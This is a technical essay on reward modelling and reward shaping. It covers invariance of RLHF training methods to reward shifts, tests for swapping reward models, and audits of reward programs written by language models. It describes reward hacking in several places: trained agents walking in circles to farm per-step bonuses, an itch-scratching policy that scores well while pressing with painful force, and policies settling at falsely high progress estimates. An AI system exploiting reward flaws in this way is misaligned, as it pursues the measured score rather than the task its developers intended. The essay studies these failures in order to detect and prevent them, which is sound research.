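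If people compare A with B, and C with D, but never a response from one pair with one from the other, then no amount of such data can rank responses across the pairs, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes. For a single prompt with four equally likely responses and β = 1, scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit the comparisons exactly as well as 1, 0, 6 and 5. The optimal policy gives C and D a combined probability of 50% under the first scores and 99.3% under the second.

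Real preference data includes only a few responses for most prompts, and people have compared very few of those the policy could produce. A neural reward model fills the gaps by generalising from similar text. *ResponseRank* (2025) says that the classical results still offer guidance here, since scores can be meaningfully compared only across responses, or features, linked by similar training comparisons. This guidance is much weaker than a guarantee, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons can disagree substantially on a trained policy's outputs.

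### A wrong preference model that can still give the right policy

A learned reward model can still be useful when it rests on a mistaken assumption about preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies comparisons of short segments of behaviour, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Knox and colleagues argue that people consider where a segment starts and ends as well as its total reward, whereas the usual assumption is that they prefer the segment with the higher total. If two robots each take two steps and only one moves towards the goal, most people prefer that one, although neither has earned any reward yet.

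Their alternative assumes that people prefer the segment with the lower regret, meaning the smaller loss compared with acting optimally. The loss from one action is the negative of its *optimal advantage*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the best return available from state s and Q*(s, a) is the best return after taking action a there. In earlier work, this assumption fitted a dataset of human preferences better than the total-reward assumption.

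The usual training procedure looks for a per-step function whose sums explain the choices. If the choices really depend on regret, the function it finds is A*, which the developer then uses as a reward. Writing out Q* gives

A*(s, a) = (average reward of a in s) + γ·(average of V*(s′)) − V*(s).

This function is the task reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over next states. The value of a terminal state is zero, so the condition on endings also holds, and the function preserves the whole policy ordering. Knox and colleagues prove directly that it preserves optimal policies. The best action in each state has zero advantage and every other action has negative advantage, so a policy that always takes a zero-reward action is optimal.

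For the delivery robot with three routes, the learned reward at the start would be 0 for the direct corridor, −0.171 for the side corridor and −0.9 for parking. Every later step, including docking, would earn 0. This function would train a perfect policy, though someone who inspected it might conclude that it had missed the point of the task.

A fitted function only approximates A*, and its most damaging error can be a constant. When the two segments in each comparison have the same length, adding a constant to every step doesn't change how well the function fits the choices. Suppose the fitted values are all 0.2 too high. The direct route then returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Parking gives −0.7 on the first step and 0.2 on every later step, for a return of 1.1, so the robot parks forever. With a negative constant, an agent may rush to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

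To remedy this, Knox and colleagues include segments that continue past the end of an episode into a zero-reward absorbing state, so that a constant error makes the fit worse. They tested this on 30 small gridworlds, with artificial preferences generated from regret. Including these segments brought the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, and greatly improved the policies trained on the fitted function. Taking the highest-scoring action in each state worked well with or without the extra segments, because a constant doesn't affect which action scores highest. In further experiments with 1,080 runs, the sign of the largest total reward around any loop strongly predicted whether training on the function or acting on it directly would do better.

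For language models, the effect depends on whether the conversation continues. If it ends after one response, the optimal advantage, A*, is the reward minus the best reward available for that prompt. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the KL-regularised optimum is also the same. In a longer conversation, A* also includes a reply's effect on later turns, which the immediate reward leaves out. Developers often train chatbots on one turn at a time, as if later turns didn't matter. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the reward model measures immediate reward, but reasonable if it has learned A*, which already includes the later turns.

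### Which training algorithms respect the equivalence

Two reward models that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy, but an algorithm may still train differently on them. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm invariant if it makes identical updates for both models, given the same prompts and responses. They prove that two methods are invariant and that the most common method at the time was not.

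Direct preference optimization (DPO) is invariant to adding a prompt-dependent shift C(x) to the reward. It substitutes β log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so C(x) cancels. Wu and colleagues show that an online version, which uses a reward model to evaluate new responses, is also invariant. Their own method, P3O, samples two responses to the same prompt and scales the update by the difference between their scores, so C(x) cancels there too.

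Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is not invariant to adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt. It compares each score with the prediction of a second network, the value function, which estimates the average score for the prompt. Suppose this network correctly predicts 0.5 for the two responses scored 1 and 0. The better response then has an advantage (score minus prediction) of +0.5 and the worse one −0.5. After a swap to a model that scores them 6 and 5, the advantages are +5.5 and +4.5 until the value function learns the new average, so PPO makes the worse response more likely if it is sampled next.

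Averaged over enough samples, the extra 5 has no effect on an unclipped policy gradient, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and so can't all rise together. In a finite batch it adds noise, and PPO's clipping can turn that noise into a lasting difference. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that leaving out the prompt-level normalising term doesn't change the optimum but can make training unstable. They mention that some developers subtract the score of a human-written response to the same prompt. This cancels C(x) exactly, whereas subtracting the average score over the whole dataset does not.

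P3O won 57% of comparisons against PPO on a dialogue dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is weak evidence that invariance itself helps, because P3O also has no value function and updates on whole responses instead of single tokens.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, removes both the shift and the scale of the rewards. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling the rewards therefore has no effect on GRPO, although it would change the KL-regularised optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this training settles, ignoring clipping. Because GRPO normalises the rewards but not the KL penalty, the effective penalty weight in large groups is β times the standard deviation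 of the rewards. They also show that, where training settles, the usual form of the penalty acts like the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, which changes the shape of the solution.

In the two-response example with β = 1, their formulas give the better response a probability of 0.707 for groups of two and 0.854 in the limit of large groups, whether the scores differ by 2 or by 0.01. With a gap of 0.01, ordinary RLHF would barely move the policy, giving the better response a probability of 0.5025. The table compares the methods on the reward changes from earlier.

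| Probability of the better response | Scores 1 and 0 | Plus 5 | Doubled | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.594 |
| KL budget of 0.111 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| GRPO, groups of two, β = 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| GRPO, large groups, β = 1 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

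With three or more responses, the log-sigmoid would generally change the KL-budget and large-group rows too. Groups of two depend only on the sign of the score difference, so increasing transforms don't affect them.

This insensitivity is a problem when the reward model is noisy. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and the division magnifies that error to the size of a real difference on another prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when training on a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

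The effective β also depends on where the code applies the KL penalty. Some implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calculates that, for a right-or-wrong reward, this wrongly scales the penalty by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate on the prompt. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so the effective β varies between prompts and drifts during training.

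Vojnovic and Yun show how to nearly recover the RLHF optimum by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and reweighting the penalty so that it acts as the ordinary KL divergence. A small discrepancy remains because each response is included in the mean it is compared with, which multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With groups of eight, the example settles at 0.706 instead of 0.731, and multiplying β by 7/8 corrects this.

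### Testing a proposed swap

One way to test a new reward model against the old one is to sample several responses to each of a representative set of prompts and score them all with both models. For each response, let d be the new score minus the old score. If the variance of d within each prompt is zero, the two models' scores on the sampled responses differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

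The variance has to be computed within each prompt, because pooling responses across prompts would mix in C(x), which can be large but is harmless. A high correlation between the two models' scores over a whole dataset can hide disagreement, because both may give high scores to easy prompts while disagreeing about which response to each prompt is better.

The size of the variance also has a meaning. The new optimum equals the old one reweighted by exp(d/β). *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that, for two nearby distributions, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logarithm of their ratio. For this swap, that gives

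KL divergence between the two optima ≈ (within-prompt variance of d) / (2β²).

The same leading term appears in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) for the distance between a starting policy and its KL-regularised optimum. When the scores of the two responses change from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0, d is 1 for the better response and 0 for the other. The variance of d under the old optimum is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the estimate is half that, 0.098. The true divergence is 0.083.

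By this formula, a small difference in scores can matter a great deal when β is small, meaning the penalty is weak. Suppose the two models' scores typically disagree by 0.05 within a prompt, after removing the shift. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the optima differ by about 0.005. At their default of β = 0.1, the optima differ by 0.125, which is 25 times as much.

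The approximation requires responses from the old optimum, and the policy trained on the old reward model is the natural substitute. Responses from the reference policy are also worth including, since they may include behaviour that the trained policy no longer produces but that would return under the new reward model. A variance estimated from a handful of responses per prompt is noisy, so the average over many prompts is more reliable than the estimate for any one prompt. The prompts with the largest values are still worth reading, because a serious change on a small group of prompts can be invisible in the average.

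If the variance is not close to zero, the next check is for a change of scale. This involves subtracting each model's mean score for each prompt, then fitting the new scores as k times the old ones, with a single k for all prompts. If the residuals are close to zero and k is positive, multiplying β by k restores the old optimum. The test should also match the training method. For GRPO, it makes more sense to compare the normalised advantages under the two models, and for best-of-n only the ranking of responses matters.

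These results compare the new reward model with the old one, not with what people want. Eisenstein and colleagues trained groups of reward models that shared mistakes, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly, and combining their scores did not stop the policy from exploiting those mistakes. A swap between two such models could pass the test with a variance near zero and still carry the mistake over. A swap can also fail the test because the new model has corrected an error in the old one. Developers need new human comparisons to find out which model is closer to people's preferences, and the most informative are those between responses that the two models rank in opposite orders.

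## Auditing a reward program written by a language model

The linear equations that compare two rewards exactly need a small environment with known transition probabilities, and a generated reward program usually runs in a simulator far too large for that. But unlike a neural reward model, the program is code that a developer can read and test on made-up inputs, calculating how much reward each bonus adds.

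### Where the task reward enters

Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2023, set the pattern for later systems. In Text2Reward, the prompt contains a short instruction, an outline of the simulator written as Python classes, and helper functions. GPT-4 returns a reward function, and a standard algorithm trains a policy on it. A user then watches videos of the policy and describes what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the code. Text2Reward uses no task score in this loop and measures success only afterwards. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, its policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on expert-written rewards.

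Eureka prompts GPT-4 with the simulator's source code, minus any existing reward code, and instructs it to write a reward program that outputs each component separately. After each round, GPT-4 receives a record of how every component and the fitness score changed during training. When Ma and colleagues left out the component histories, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%. The policies never train on the fitness function, which can be as simple as a check of whether a cabinet door has opened past a set point.

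Most later systems also use the task score only for selection. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) re-implements published methods in a common framework. Of the 12 methods that revise programs after training, eight rank the programs by the benchmark's task score, one shows the score to the language model without ranking by it, and three never use it. In one of those three, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) assume that no fitness function exists for the racing game and ask a vision-language model which of two trained drivers is better.

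The task reward can also be part of the training reward. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) train teams of agents in a cooking game on the task reward plus λ times the program's output. They add the task reward outside the generated code, so the language model can't leave it out. The program receives the task reward as an input and could subtract some of it, but a limit on the program's output restricts how much.

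### What selection by task score establishes

Selection checks a reward program by evaluating the policies trained with it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, notes that selection compares Eureka's code with the task's requirements. By contrast, Code-as-Monitor, which generates code to monitor robots as they work, tests only whether its code runs.

However, the program's optimum may be a policy that no training run reached. In the delivery robot example, the bonus makes the side corridor worth 0.029 more than the direct one. If training stops while the robot still takes the direct corridor, the program gets a perfect task score and is selected. With more training, the robot may learn that the side corridor earns more reward and switch to it, even though it is the worse route.

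Eureka's scoring could hide such a switch. Ma and colleagues score each training run by the highest fitness among ten checkpoints, so a policy that succeeds halfway through and then deteriorates keeps its best score. They retrain each final program five times, which guards against one lucky run but doesn't reveal a later decline. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet, and their best reward schedule had an average peak success of 0.389 but a final success of 0.163. Unstable learning can also cause such a fall, so it doesn't prove that the reward's optimum is in the wrong place.

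A developer who only needs a policy can keep the checkpoint that scored well, test it on fresh episodes and ignore which policy would maximize the program's reward. But if someone reuses the program with longer training, a different learner or a changed simulator, the earlier score doesn't guarantee that the new policy will perform well.

Rising scores also don't show that the program is approaching a known good reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* computed the distance between each round's best program and the benchmark's own dense reward, using a measure that ignores potential shaping. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. The distance had almost no correlation with the task score. Distance from a hand-written dense reward isn't evidence of a fault, just as negative correlation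 with one wasn't for Eureka's programs.

Any flaw in the score also affects selection. In the same study, 9 of 67 learned policies for a humanoid robot earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards and rocking in place. Another policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

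### Generated rewards in 13 environments

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how generated reward programs go wrong in nine small grid worlds and four simulated robots. The experiments trained every policy with PPO and used 10 random seeds in most conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a separate program for each seed. In the one-shot condition, the policy trained on the first program. In the refined condition, Claude could revise its program up to three times. Before each revision, it saw its code and the success rate, mean reward and automatic warnings from a 500-episode trial run. A new policy then trained on the final program for 3,000 episodes. The table shows success over the last 100 episodes in four of the grid worlds.

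| Environment | No shaping | One-shot program | Refined program | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, unlock a door, reach the goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor (a harder key-and-door task) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (reach the goal without touching lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (navigate between rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

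One-shot scores on DoorKey-8×8 had a standard deviation of 47 points across seeds, close to the largest possible given their average, so most programs either nearly solved the task or almost completely failed. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained with five programs, using the same five seeds for each. They attributed 96% of the variation to the program, with an interval from 66% to 100%. One good result is therefore weak evidence that the next program from the same prompt will do well.

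A written list of common mistakes, which only the refined condition included, partly explains the gains from refinement. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with three language models on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, giving both conditions a full description of the interface, the same static warnings and the same first program. Refinement changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

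This suggests that much of the benefit is available before the first training run, though with only 10 seeds and wide intervals, it doesn't show that refinement is useless. With the better prompt, Haiku's one-shot programs averaged 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, compared with 58.3% and 31.2% in the main experiment. An alternative that generated two programs and revised them without warnings used the same number of model calls and training episodes as refinement and averaged higher on both tasks, though again not significantly.

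On LavaGap and FourRooms, training without reward shaping performed best. The reward programs may have changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning, and distinguishing these requires reading the code.

### The price of a bonus for walking

Wang and colleagues describe two common failures. In *reward flooding*, small bonuses on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In *semantic or API misunderstanding*, the program uses the environment's variables or action numbers incorrectly. They also describe a rarer failure, in which the bonus is too small to guide learning.

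In the paper's main example of flooding, a program for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a bonus of 0.02 on every step forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0. If the program passes the task reward through unscaled, finishing earns a reward of at most 1. An agent next to the goal can then get at most 1.02 by stepping onto it, about half of what it would get by walking forever.

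Starting further from the goal doesn't make reaching it optimal. Reaching the goal after T forward steps returns at most 2 − 0.98 × 0.99^(T−1), which is below 2 for every T. The optimal policy under this program is to avoid the goal, so better training would make the agent avoid it more reliably.

Walking in circles requires turns, which earn nothing, so it is worth less than 2.0. Repeating two forward steps and a turn is worth about 1.34, which is still more than 1.02. Circling is worth more than 1.02 whenever more than about 51% of the steps are forward. A time limit removes the problem only if it is short, because uninterrupted walking exceeds 1.02 after 71 steps.

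Smaller bonuses can also matter. One of Haiku's first drafts for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key. An agent that held the key forever would collect a discounted total of 1.0, as much as the maximum reward for finishing. In the trial run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. After three revisions, one of which removed this bonus, the final policy reached 99%.

### Does the program keep the task reward?

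An audit can start by tracing the task reward through the code. In the programs that Wang and colleagues print, the output starts as a copy of the task reward, and later lines add to it. The auditor should check every branch, because an early return or a later assignment can discard the task reward in some situations, and rescaling can shrink it.

If the program keeps the task reward unchanged, the two rewards differ by exactly the sum of the added terms, and the remaining checks can examine those terms one at a time. Passing this check does not show that the terms are harmless, since the flooding program could pass it.

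A program that drops the task reward may still have the right optimum. For example, the optimal advantage function gives the delivery robot no reward for docking but still trains a perfect policy. However, the added-term argument no longer applies. Many replacement programs include their own success bonus, and the auditor can at least compare the bonus's condition with the environment's success flag on recorded episodes. If they agree, the bonus fires at the right moments in those episodes, but the other terms could still make avoiding success more rewarding.

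### Is each added term a difference of potentials?

Next, the auditor checks whether each added term, or their sum, is potential-based shaping with the learner's own γ and a terminal potential of zero. If so, the policy ordering is unchanged. This is the only check in the audit that can certify that the optimal policy is preserved.

Many programs reward progress as the old distance to the goal minus the new one, which is nearly correct but omits γ. With Φ equal to minus the distance, the correct term is the old distance minus γ times the new one. If γ = 0.99, the usual code adds an extra penalty of 0.01 times the new distance on every step. That penalty mostly encourages the agent to move towards the goal, but the guarantee no longer holds. Episodes that end away from the goal, for instance in lava, cause another problem because the distance, and therefore Φ, isn't zero there.

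Auditing programs with memory takes more care. Wang and colleagues let the code store notes during an episode, such as whether it has already given the bonus for picking up the key. The proof still works if Φ is allowed to depend on these notes, but a one-time bonus doesn't meet its conditions. To match a bonus of 0.2, Φ would have to rise to 0.202 when the agent picks up the key. The program would then have to subtract about 0.002 from the reward on each later step and 0.202 on the last one. Programs that give milestone bonuses don't normally make these subtractions.

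When the code is too complicated to check with algebra, the auditor can use Jenner and colleagues' comparison of two routes with the same start and end. In a grid world, eight left turns bring the agent back to its starting position, and so does repeating a step forward and a left turn four times, if nothing blocks the way. The forward bonus has a discounted total of 0 over the first route and about 0.078 over the second, so it isn't potential-based. Equal totals would not have settled whether it was.

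A program that fails this check can still be good. Wang and colleagues say that their rewards don't guarantee policy invariance, and this applies even to the program that reached 99%. A developer can accept such a program based on its measured results, or rebuild its terms as potentials.

### Can the agent collect any bonus repeatedly?

For each term that isn't potential-based, the auditor should check whether the agent can collect it repeatedly. A bonus b collected every n steps is worth b / (1 − γⁿ). Suppose a program adds 0.25 whenever a door opens, without recording that it has already given the bonus, and the agent can close the door again. With γ = 0.99, opening the door every second step is then worth about 12.6.

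If the agent can reach a loop with a higher return than any way of finishing the task, the reward program has changed the optimal policy. Proving this doesn't require a training run, and a good score from a trained policy doesn't disprove it. Capping the program's output per step, as Urgun and Gungor do, limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. For example, a cap of 0.02 would leave the flooding program unchanged.

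Repeated penalties need the same calculation. A penalty of 0.02 per step can add up to 2.0 in an endless run. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal may then get a higher return by ending the episode in lava than by continuing to search.

Finding no loop rules out flooding, but a bonus that can be collected only once can still change which behavior is optimal. The delivery robot can collect the side-corridor bonus only once, yet it changes route because the direct corridor doesn't earn that bonus. In DoorKey, every successful run has to pick up the key and open the door. One-time bonuses for these two events can't make it better to stop short of the goal, since an agent that has collected both still gains by finishing. They can make it worthwhile to reach the key slightly sooner and the goal slightly later. The auditor should therefore check whether the best way of doing the task would collect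 each one-time bonus anyway.

### Does the program read the interface correctly?

In MiniGrid, the grid-world library that Wang and colleagues used, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward. Some one-shot programs treated these numbers as compass directions. With this mistake, a bonus meant for moving might reward the agent for turning in place, and the arithmetic in the previous checks would then apply to the wrong behaviour.

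Much of this is easy to prevent by listing every action, observation code and available field in the prompt. When the prompt did this, all the first and final programs from the three language models passed an automatic check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. But more information about each event doesn't always help. In a test with five seeds on KeyCorridor, success was 55.2% when programs could read text descriptions of events and 86.8% when they couldn't. The generated code suggested that the descriptions had encouraged overly specific rules.

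Unit tests can detect a valid number with the wrong meaning, which an automatic check of names and ranges can't. The auditor writes a few transitions by hand and compares the program's output with the behavior described in the code comments. For example, picking up the key should earn a reward the first time, but picking it up again or turning on the spot should earn nothing. Plotting the output against one input at a time shows whether the reward changes in the wrong direction. The Eureka program uses the right variables and runs without error, but a plot would show that its penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, when it should grow.

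These tests establish that the code does what its author apparently intended in the cases tried, but not that this intention serves the task. The forward bonus, for example, would pass all of them.

### Do shaped return and task success diverge in a short run?

In the last check, the auditor trains a policy briefly and records the shaped return and the task success separately. If the return climbs while success stays near zero, flooding is a likely cause, and the auditor should recheck the terms that supply most of the return.

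Wang and colleagues automated this check with a rule that warns of reward hacking when the mean shaped return is above 0.5 and success is below 20%. The rule catches some flooding but also raises false alarms. In a test with three seeds, removing it increased success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and did no harm on DoorKey-8×8. A sound program can easily trigger the rule. If the key and the door each give a reward of 0.5, an agent that always opens the door but reaches the goal in only one episode in ten has a mean return of at least 1, though it may still be learning.

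The rule failed on two robot running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no success flag, so recorded success was always zero, while returns could be around 2,000. The rule therefore produced a hacking warning in every trial run, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working. Replacing the rule with one based on the trend in return stopped these warnings but didn't clearly improve performance.

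A trial that reveals no exploit is also weak evidence that the reward is sound, because a policy that hasn't learned much may not have found the exploit yet. In the RHyVE experiments, Wu and colleagues copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly under a different candidate reward, and compared the copies on the task. On the cabinet task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward meant for early training, and the winner became stable only once the policy was more competent. This timing matters for systems such as *ORSO* (2024), which saves computation by choosing among candidate rewards while their policies are still training. The length of the trial runs matters too, as Wang and colleagues' refined programs for KeyCorridor averaged 49% success with runs of 300 episodes and 100% with runs of 800, though with only three seeds each.

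Testing a reward program on recorded behaviour requires no new training. CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rejects a program unless it scores stored successes above stored failures. The Gran Turismo system drops the candidates that agree least with its earlier preferences between drivers. Under the flooding program, a success after 30 forward steps has a discounted return of at most 1.27, while a failed episode of 300 forward steps has a return of 1.90. The program would therefore fail such a test if the records included an agent walking aimlessly for that long, and would otherwise pass.

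## Building a generated score into the task reward without moving the optimum

A reward program written by a language model can change which policies are optimal because nothing restricts what it adds to the reward. To prevent this, a developer can keep the task reward, ask the model only to score how promising each state is, and add the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the model's score for state s. The telescoping argument holds for any bounded Φ, so wrong scores can slow learning but can't change which policies are optimal. This guarantee requires the code to compute the term correctly, and some published systems deviate from it in small but important ways.

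### A planner, a controller and a progress score

Hounwanou and colleagues designed a training system around this idea. A language model reads the task and a text description of the starting state, then writes a plan of up to 12 subgoals, such as "pick up the key". A policy trained with PPO chooses the individual actions, given the state and the current subgoal g. After each step, a completion check determines whether to move on to the next subgoal. The check can be an event flag from the environment, a trained classifier or another call to the language model. The model also revises the plan at regular intervals and whenever the agent spends too long on one subgoal.

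Given a separate prompt, the language model scores how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, from 0 to 1. Multiplying this score by a constant c gives the potential Φ(s, g). Since the potential depends on the subgoal g as well as the state s, the proof that the optimum is unchanged has to treat the pair (s, g) as the state.

Hounwanou and colleagues prove a result about the optimum but do not claim that the system learns faster or performs better than others. They tested the planner separately, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on 20 MiniGrid tasks. On average, its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions, even though a match required only half of the important words to overlap. The plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the hand-written solutions.

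In a pilot on a small key-and-door task, the system succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and plain PPO in 28.1%, with three runs each and far too little training for either to master the task. The pilot didn't test the progress scores, because it ran with c = 0 to avoid the weeks that scoring every step would have taken on the available processors. The subgoals didn't help. The completion check looked for phrases such as "pick up X", but the planner wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall", so the agent never advanced past its first subgoal.

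### An accidental bonus for switching subgoals

If the formula is right, a poor plan can't move the optimum. But the paper's shaping term is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), which holds the subgoal fixed across the step. The algorithm computes this term first and updates the subgoal afterwards. If the subgoal changes from g to g′ after step t, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g). The two no longer cancel, and the sum keeps an extra

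γ^(t+1) [Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

When the agent completes a subgoal, its score for that subgoal is close to 1 and its score for the next one is usually low. The leftover is then a discounted bonus of up to c for moving on to the next subgoal.

This is enough to change the delivery robot's route. Suppose the planner writes a bad plan that tells the robot to enter the side corridor and then reach the dock. Let c = 0.222, and let the score be 1 when the robot completes the first subgoal and 0 otherwise. Entering the side corridor earns 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2. In the earlier example with a fixed potential, the next step cancelled this reward. Here the subgoal has changed by then and the potential for the new subgoal is 0, so the robot keeps the 0.2. The side corridor returns 0.929 and the direct corridor returns 0.9, so the wrong route is optimal.

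The plan's last subgoal has no successor, so a plan of eight subgoals gives at most seven of these bonuses. But each revision of the plan can start a new series, so in principle an agent could keep collecting bonuses instead of finishing. Neither of the paper's experiments could have revealed this problem, because the three-state example has no subgoals, and the pilot had no shaping and never changed subgoal.

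The fix is to update the subgoal first and then use γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), as the shaping theorem requires when the state is the pair (s, g). Entering the side corridor now earns nothing, and that route returns 0.729 again. The corrected terms cancel along every run, regardless of how the subgoals are chosen, so revising the plan on a timer or after a failure is also safe. The terminal potential must still be zero.

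The repaired term immediately penalizes the agent for completing a subgoal, because the potential drops from nearly c to nearly 0. A better potential is c/12 times the sum of the current score and the count of completed subgoals, with the count capped at 11. Completing a subgoal then raises the count as the score resets. This potential still preserves the optimum, because the count can be part of the state.

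A language model may also score the same state differently on two calls. The proof requires the same score when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves, so the code should store the arrival score and reuse it on the next step, which also saves a call. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the scores are malformed or out of range. But even a default value for a malformed answer is harmless if it is bounded and the code uses it both when the agent arrives and when it leaves.

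### Paying for raw progress

Leaving out γ, as many generated programs do when they reward progress towards a goal, is an even easier mistake. The reward is then the plain increase in the score:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is correct shaping. Over an endless run, the other part adds up to (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later potentials, so it rewards the agent for spending time in high-scoring states.

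The difference is small on each step but adds up. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot waits forever in a state with a score of 0.9. Correct shaping rewards the robot for getting there, then subtracts 0.009 for every step it stays, until the penalties have cancelled the reward. Raw progress gives no penalty for waiting, so the robot keeps the reward for getting most of the way.

This matters most when the last step is risky. Suppose a robot at progress 0.9 has to push a plug into a socket and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, progress drops to 0 and it can't try again. Under a task reward of 1 for success, trying is always better than waiting. If the developer adds the raw change in progress to that reward, waiting earns 0, success earns 1 + 0.1, and failure earns −0.9. Trying then earns 2p − 0.9 on average, so the optimal policy is to wait when the chance of success is below 45%. With correct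 shaping and a terminal potential of zero, trying earns p − 0.9 on average and waiting earns −0.9, so trying is better for any p above zero.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same leftover sum and calls the result a "semantic trap". Its potential comes from a vision-language model trained on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model compares two moments of a task from several camera angles and estimates the progress between them. The policy trains on a completion reward plus correctly discounted shaping. On three tasks with real robots, the average success rate was 85.0% with the policy-invariant form and 41.3% without it. Tan and colleagues report that policies trained without it reached good-enough states and stayed there. The raw-progress reward they criticise also lacks a separate completion reward, so the missing discount may not explain the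 whole drop.

Across ten simulated tasks, shaping hardly changed final success (81.0%, compared with 79.9% for the sparse reward), but training reached most of that success rate in 395 episodes instead of 560. We would expect this pattern if shaping speeds up learning without changing the optimum. On eight real-world tasks, the gap in success was much larger (95.2% compared with 68.0%), but the two systems also used different learning methods.

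The weak point is the completion reward. Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that nobody has to watch the robot. The shaping theorem then preserves the optimum for the objective "make the estimate reach 0.95", which may differ from completing the task. If the policy finds a position that the model wrongly scores at 0.96, stopping there earns the full reward with or without shaping. Tan and colleagues recognise that the model may give falsely high scores in unfamiliar situations, and offer an optional check that gives less weight to estimates when two ways of computing them disagree. In a separate test, the model judged the outcomes of 180 recorded attempts with 92.8% accuracy, which is good for recordings, but training can steer a policy toward the remaining errors. An independent test of completion, such as an electrical contact in the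 socket, would make the guarantee apply to the real task.

### Scores from noisy comparisons

It is often easier for a language model to compare two states than to score one. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback*, asked language models which of two consecutive states was closer to the goal and fitted a score to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. If 90% of repeated calls prefer the same state, the fitted gap between the two scores is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. At 60% it is 0.4, and at 50% it is zero. Rewarding the difference between successive scores therefore gives the agent almost no reward where the language model's answers are split almost evenly.

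Lin and colleagues describe this as a potential-based method, but they leave out γ, subtract a fixed penalty for each step, and replace the task reward with the result. The invariance theorem covers none of these changes, and Müller and Kudenko point out that the method can produce suboptimal policies.

The method depends on omitting γ. With γ included and no task reward, every policy would have the same return over an endless run, so the agent would have nothing to learn. Without γ, and ignoring the step penalty, the return is a constant plus (1 − γ) times what the agent would get if the reward for each state were its score. Over endless runs, score differences therefore rank policies in the same order as the scores would. When an episode ends, score differences value the final state as if the agent stayed there forever, whereas using the scores directly gives no further reward, which can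 make it better never to finish.

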